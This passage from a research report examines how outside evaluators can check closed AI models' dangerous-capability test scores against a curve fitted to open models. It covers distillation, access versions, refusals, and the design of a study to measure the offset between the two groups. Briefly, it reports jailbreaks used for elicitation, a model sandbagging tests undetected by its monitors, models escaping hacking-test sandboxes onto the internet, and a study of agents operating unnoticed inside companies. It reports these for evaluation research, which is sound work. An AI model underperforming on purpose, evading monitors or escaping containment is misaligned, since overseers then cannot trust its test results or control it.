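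GPT-5.5 seems to have been ahead of trend only in hacking. If the general index rises 14 points a year, projecting from o1-mini (September 2024) predicts about 159 for April 2026, and projecting from o3 (April 2025) predicts 161. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 an index of 158.2, slightly below both. Combined with its three-month lead in hacking, this suggests a residual of roughly +0.5 logits. The estimate is rough because each projection starts from a single model and both indices are uncertain.

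CAISI's separate benchmarks offer an indirect check for Mythos Preview. The model scored higher than GPT-5.5 in software and hacking, but not in science. Its hacking looks about as good as expected on a curve based on software skill, but would look unusually strong on one based on science questions.

The evidence for both halves of that comparison is weak. Most of Mythos Preview's software lead over GPT-5.5 comes from SWE-bench Verified, and the two models are almost level on the private PortBench. Its hacking lead may also be larger than in CAISI's figures, because several of the tests first used to compare the two models were too easy to show a difference between them. Mythos Preview probably had some lead in general capability, so its residual is more likely to be between 0 and 0.8 logits than above 0.8.

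Epoch AI also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, from the much stronger version that selected organisations received in April. If the early version was about three months ahead of trend and the later one seven, the difference is about 0.5 logits. A developer that tested an early checkpoint honestly and thoroughly but released a later one could therefore have a suspiciously negative residual. Evaluators should ask which version produced the published score.

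The jump is mainly in writing exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in finding new flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Anthropic had also funded a large search with up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, heavily checked networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A residual estimated from exploit tests shouldn't be applied to predictions of how well a model finds vulnerabilities.

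### What these residuals would do to a prediction

In the worked example, the curve predicted 71 per cent for a closed model whose developer reported 55. The table shows how that prediction would change if the closed model deviated from the curve as much as each of these models did. The hacking figures come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Training or model | Deviation in logits | Expected score | How 55% would look |
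|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, half the biology data | About 0 | 71% | Too low |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data removed | −0.8 | 52% | Normal |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.5 | 80% | Much too low |
| GLM-5.3, extra hacking practice | +0.9 | 86% | Much too low |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0 to +0.8 | 71–84% | Too low |

Several of these deviations exceed the example's prediction margin of 0.47 logits. If a closed developer had trained its model as Z.ai did, weak testing could lower the model's score from 86 to 71 per cent, exactly the original prediction, and the comparison would not reveal the problem. If the developer had removed data as Moonshot did, an accurate score of 52 per cent would raise a false alarm about the testing. An evaluator needs at least a rough description of the training before treating either result as evidence about the testing.

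### Distillation from closed models

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Open models distilled from closed models may pick up some of the closed models' balance of strengths, which would make a curve fitted to open models more likely to hold for closed ones.

Developers who distill a closed model can copy only what the service will produce, and many closed services refuse risky hacking requests. A model distilled from such services could learn coding and science but little about exploits. It would then have a high general index and a disappointing hacking score, as Kimi K3 did. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason that Kimi K3 is so far behind the American models on exploits.

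Less training on security tasks would produce the same pattern. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both improved greatly at exploits after more reinforcement learning, a method that doesn't require copying a stronger model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for that model's results is that Z.ai is very good at training models.

Experiments on copying dangerous skills through distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, have given mixed results. Distillation helped an open model considerably in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry study but hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. Neither result shows how much distillation contributed to current open models.

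Researchers could test whether distillation causes the shortfall by comparing distilled and undistilled models on two sets of equally difficult tasks, one that closed services usually refuse and one they answer freely. If it does, the distilled models should do worse only on the first set. The researchers would need developers to disclose which models they distilled from and on what subjects.

Distillation also takes time to make open models resemble closed ones. When a closed developer trains a model in a new way, open developers can't copy the new skills until they have access to the model's outputs. A prediction curve that relies on this resemblance will be least reliable for newly released closed models, which are the ones outside evaluators most want to check.

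## What comparison with a closed model still requires from its developer

Outside evaluators can build the calibration curve without any developer's help. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers, without ever querying either developer's service. It could also have removed the models' refusals or fine-tuned them without asking anyone.

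The closed model's score depends on its developer. Evaluators can use the score the developer published, ask for a special version to test themselves, or test the public product with its safeguards on. For a fair comparison, the version tested must show the closed model's abilities as fully as strong elicitation shows those of the open models. Otherwise, the residual reflects the choice of version as well as any fault in the testing.

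### Versions that evaluators have tested

| Version of the closed model | What can still lower its score | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Filters, refusals, no training for the test | The seven closed models in CyberDualEval |
| System-level safeguards off | Refusals, no training for the test | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview at CAISI |
| Reduced-refusal version | Remaining refusals, no training for the test | GPT-5.5 at CAISI and UK AISI |
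| Helpful-only version | No training for the test | o3 in OpenAI's own biology tests |
| Version that outsiders can fine-tune | Limits of the evaluators' method | None found from 2025 or 2026 |

Some outsiders have had helpful-only access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a helpful-only or base version without filters among the model versions OpenAI had given to outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biology experts using helpful-only models to work through scenarios of their own. The experts rated how much the model would help a novice. These ratings are useful for judging risk, but they don't provide a benchmark score to plot.

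Fine-tuning access is much rarer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from 2023 and reports that no outside evaluator has piloted full access to a closed model's internal workings. Customers can fine-tune some closed models, such as GPT-4o, through a commercial service, but evaluators would need a service that accepts training data on hacking or weapons.

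Jailbreaks don't require a special version of the model, but they are an unreliable substitute for one. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that made the model answer every malicious hacking request in OpenAI's set. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, so a second team might not be able to repeat the test.

### How the version changes the residual

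Suppose the closed model in the worked example lies exactly on the curve, so it would score 70.6 per cent with full elicitation. Suppose also that skipping the domain training lowers its score by 0.2 logits, that the model refuses 5 per cent of the tasks at random, and that public filters block 40 per cent of the rest.

| Version | Score | Residual in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fully elicited | 70.6% | 0 |
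| Helpful-only | 66.3% | −4.3 |
| System-level safeguards off | 63.0% | −7.6 |
| Public product | 37.8% | −32.8 |

The prediction interval ran from about 60 to 79 per cent, so only the public product's score would raise a flag. But a score of 63 per cent is about three points above the bottom of the interval, so a small additional fault in the testing would trigger the flag. The evaluators would then blame the testers for a shortfall that came mostly from the version tested.

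How much refusals affect the comparison depends on the subject. Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version of o3 for their hacking comparison because it refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. For biology, they used the helpful-only version to approximate what an attacker could get from the public model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

When SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 on biology with the filters off, the model still refused so often on one set of agent tasks that the refusals limited the analysis. The kind of access CAISI had may therefore be good enough for technical hacking tasks, but biology needs a version with few or no refusals.

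CAISI had a reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.5. When its experts probed the model's hacking skills, they used the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal one when it refused. This is a sensible way to explore the model's abilities, but the result describes a combination of two versions. For biology, OpenAI's summary includes only CAISI's finding of no broad increase in security-relevant capabilities over a helpful-only GPT-5, so there is again no score to plot.

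UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 66.7 per cent of its expert-level hacking tasks on a single attempt, with a margin of error of 15.9 points. That margin spans a range about 1.5 logits wide, compared with 0.94 for the prediction interval in the worked example. The prediction interval allows for typical scatter in a new model's score, but not for the added uncertainty of a test this small. OpenAI also doesn't specify in its summary whether the figure comes from the launch version or the reduced-refusal version.

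Refusals can also raise a published score. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra counts refusals on some biology tests as successes to get a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that the few large rises in Astra's scores are probably artefacts of this adjustment. If a model solves 30 per cent of the tasks and refuses another 30 per cent, this method gives it a score of 60. Against an expected score of 45, its residual is +15. If it would have solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, its score would be 43 and its residual −2. Evaluators therefore need separate success and refusal rates.

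Even a helpful-only version may not show everything the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it normally hides its abilities. Fine-tuning would be a useful check, because it often recovers abilities that prompts alone don't reveal.

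The general-capability index and the dangerous-capability score should come from the same version of the closed model, as with an edited open model. If only a few organisations can use the reduced-refusal version, they or the developer would have to run the general benchmarks on it too.

### Time, publication and participation

Evaluators rarely get enough time with a model for strong elicitation. The Future of Life Institute puts the longest continuous access to an OpenAI model before release at two to three weeks. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing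 tests but usually can't design new ones or re-run those that failed. Fine-tuning a model and then testing it properly would be even harder.

Developers may also control what evaluators publish. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI treat the outputs of its unreleased models, and any work evaluators produce with them, as confidential, and require OpenAI's written approval for publication. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that several outside evaluators have published their work after review. Still, the developer whose testing is being checked could block publication of the difference between the model's predicted and measured results.

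A developer can also refuse access altogether. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Most outsiders could not test the model when it came out on 1 September either, because only approved partners could use it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June, temporary American export restrictions had barred foreign users from two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

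Evaluators may be unable to measure even the general capability of a restricted model. Access is also voluntary, so if developers who test carefully are more willing to grant it, the closed models in a study will tend to be better tested than closed models in general.

### Shared benchmarks also rely on developers

Even when an outside organization creates a benchmark, the scores may come from the developers of the models being tested. Epoch AI built a hacking index from about 15 benchmarks to assess Mythos Preview, and the scores for five of them came mainly from developers' system cards and posts. Irregular created one of the five, CyScenarioBench, but Epoch AI took the results from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the companies' numbers were comparable.

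Two of the five test sets are OpenAI's own, including one made up of 15 simulated networks kept inside the company. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of these, meaning it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts at each. Outsiders can't run open models on these networks, so they can't fit a curve for this test unless OpenAI runs the models for them.

CVE-Bench is public, but to plot OpenAI's score against a curve of open models' scores, evaluators still need the exact list of challenges OpenAI ran and the same instructions it gave its model. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems with the rest, and gave the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. An outsider who gave open models all 40 challenges with a description of each flaw would be running an easier test.

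Anyone comparing models also needs to know which version of the closed model each score describes. Epoch AI's data for Mythos Preview include an early checkpoint's score on CTI-REALM, a test of cyber defence, and an ExploitBench score from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Treating both as scores for one model would combine two versions whose hacking ability differed by roughly half a logit. The two GPT-5.5 checkpoints that SecureBio tested also differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final one.

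### Training the models and keeping them secure

Outside researchers can build the curve without permission if they have the expertise and equipment. OpenAI says it had outsiders review its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and skills.

Government institutes are probably the best-placed outsiders. CAISI has run GLM-5.2 on several kinds of high-end chip, although training a model that size takes more hardware than running it. An institute could first test its own method on gpt-oss, using data as close as possible to what Wallace and colleagues describe. If its version scored as high as OpenAI's, the institute would have good evidence that it can elicit a model's capabilities as well as a developer can. If its version scored, say, 0.3 logits lower, the institute could use that gap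 as a rough estimate of how far its versions of other open models might fall short.

If the institute succeeded, it would have a dangerous model to protect. OpenAI did not release the weights of its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss. When it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" hacking level in OpenAI's safety policy, it encrypted the model's checkpoints, tightened access and monitored all use that involved tools. An outside team that trained a leading open model for hacking might need similar protections.

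A thief can already download the original open model, so the danger added by stealing the fine-tuned version depends on how much the training improved it. A gain of four percentage points would add little danger, but a gain as large as the one Z.ai's training gave GLM-5.3 would add a great deal. The team won't know how large the gain will be until training is under way, so it should secure the project from the start. It should also protect the training data, because someone else could use them to repeat the work.

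Evaluators also have to contain the model while it runs. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models escaped the intended limits of third-party hacking tests and reached the public internet, including one that involved UK AISI's simulated networks. The models were running with reduced safeguards, as they would be in any strong attempt to elicit their capabilities. When a team modifies an open model, no provider monitors its requests, so the team has to isolate the test machines and do the monitoring itself.

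### Uses of a partial comparison

An imperfect comparison can still be informative, especially when the closed model does well. Filters, refusals and a lack of domain training all tend to lower its score. If the score reaches the curve anyway, they probably had little effect. This reasoning fails if closed models have a large positive offset or if the developer counted refusals as successes, so evaluators have to rule out both first.

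When the score is low, the developer may be able to explain it without giving anyone access to the model. Even a yes-or-no answer could help. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. In the worked example, evaluators could ask whether any internal version had scored above 60 per cent on the same test. A "yes" would show that the published 55 per cent was not the model's limit.

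Changes in the residual across one developer's models are also easier to interpret than a single residual. A residual combines the transfer offset c with the elicitation shortfall u, and neither is known. But if a developer's last three models had residuals near −0.1 logits and the next has −0.7, something about the training or the testing has probably changed. Evaluators can ask about that change without knowing c, but they would miss testing that had always been weak in the same way.

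Partial access may be enough for a nearly fair comparison of hacking ability. Refusals on technical tasks are rare, and current evaluators can already get the filters switched off. The remaining difference is that the open models have been trained in hacking. Evaluators could reduce this difference by plotting a second curve from open models that no longer refuse but have had no hacking training. That curve would be a better match for CAISI's closed-model scores, although it would not measure any model's full ability.

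### A study to measure the transfer offset

To estimate c directly, one outside body would have to elicit several closed models as fully as the open ones. It would remove refusals from the models in both groups, fine-tune all the models with the same data and budget, and give them the same tools, attempts and token limits. It would run both the general and the dangerous-capability tests on the resulting versions. If the elicitation is equally complete for both groups, u no longer distorts the estimate of c, and the remaining difference between the groups at equal general capability is the offset.

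The closed models should overlap with the open ones in general capability, so that the estimate doesn't depend on extending the line. Older closed models would work, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an index of about 150, close to the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. Developers might also be more willing to provide a model that is no longer their best. But newer models may have a different offset, particularly if the developer has since added a lot of hacking practice to their training.

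If both groups have the same average index, the 95 per cent margin of error for c is

t × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of open and closed models, s is the scatter around the line, and t is the same kind of multiplier as in the prediction interval. The table gives the margins in logits for two amounts of scatter.

| Models in each group | Scatter of 0.1 | Scatter of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
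| 4 | ±0.18 | ±0.55 |
| 8 | ±0.11 | ±0.32 |
| 18 | ±0.07 | ±0.20 |

An offset of about 0.2 logits was enough to cancel the flag in the worked example. With the larger scatter, which looks more realistic for hacking, a study would need about 18 models in each group to measure the offset c that precisely, and more if some of the models were related. But a study with eight in each group could show whether closed models are a whole logit better at writing exploits, as the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 suggested.

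The outside body should also test every model in its ordinary set-up before the extra training. Each model is then its own control, so differences between families matter less. If full elicitation raised the open models' scores by 0.5 logits on average and the closed models' by 0.2, evaluators could use those figures to adjust later comparisons made with only ordinary access. Comparing the two averages would also show whether fine-tuning helps open models more than closed ones.

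Developers could keep their weights on their own servers and let evaluators work with the model through interfaces like those Charnock and colleagues describe. The outside body could send its training tasks and grading rules through such an interface, and the developer's own system would do the training. To check that this system trains models as well as the outside body's does, the developer and the outside body could each train the same open model and compare the results.

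Several competing developers have already cooperated with the same evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment over the same month for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to their most capable internal models. The pilot studied whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without anyone knowing, so it didn't measure the offset. But two models from each of the four companies would make up the eight closed models in the table and give a first indication of whether the offset differs between developers.

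METR also stated publicly that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. A study of the offset would need a similar commitment, preferably before testing starts. The outside body could publish the open models' curve first and agree with the developers to release every closed model's score, whether it falls above or below the curve.
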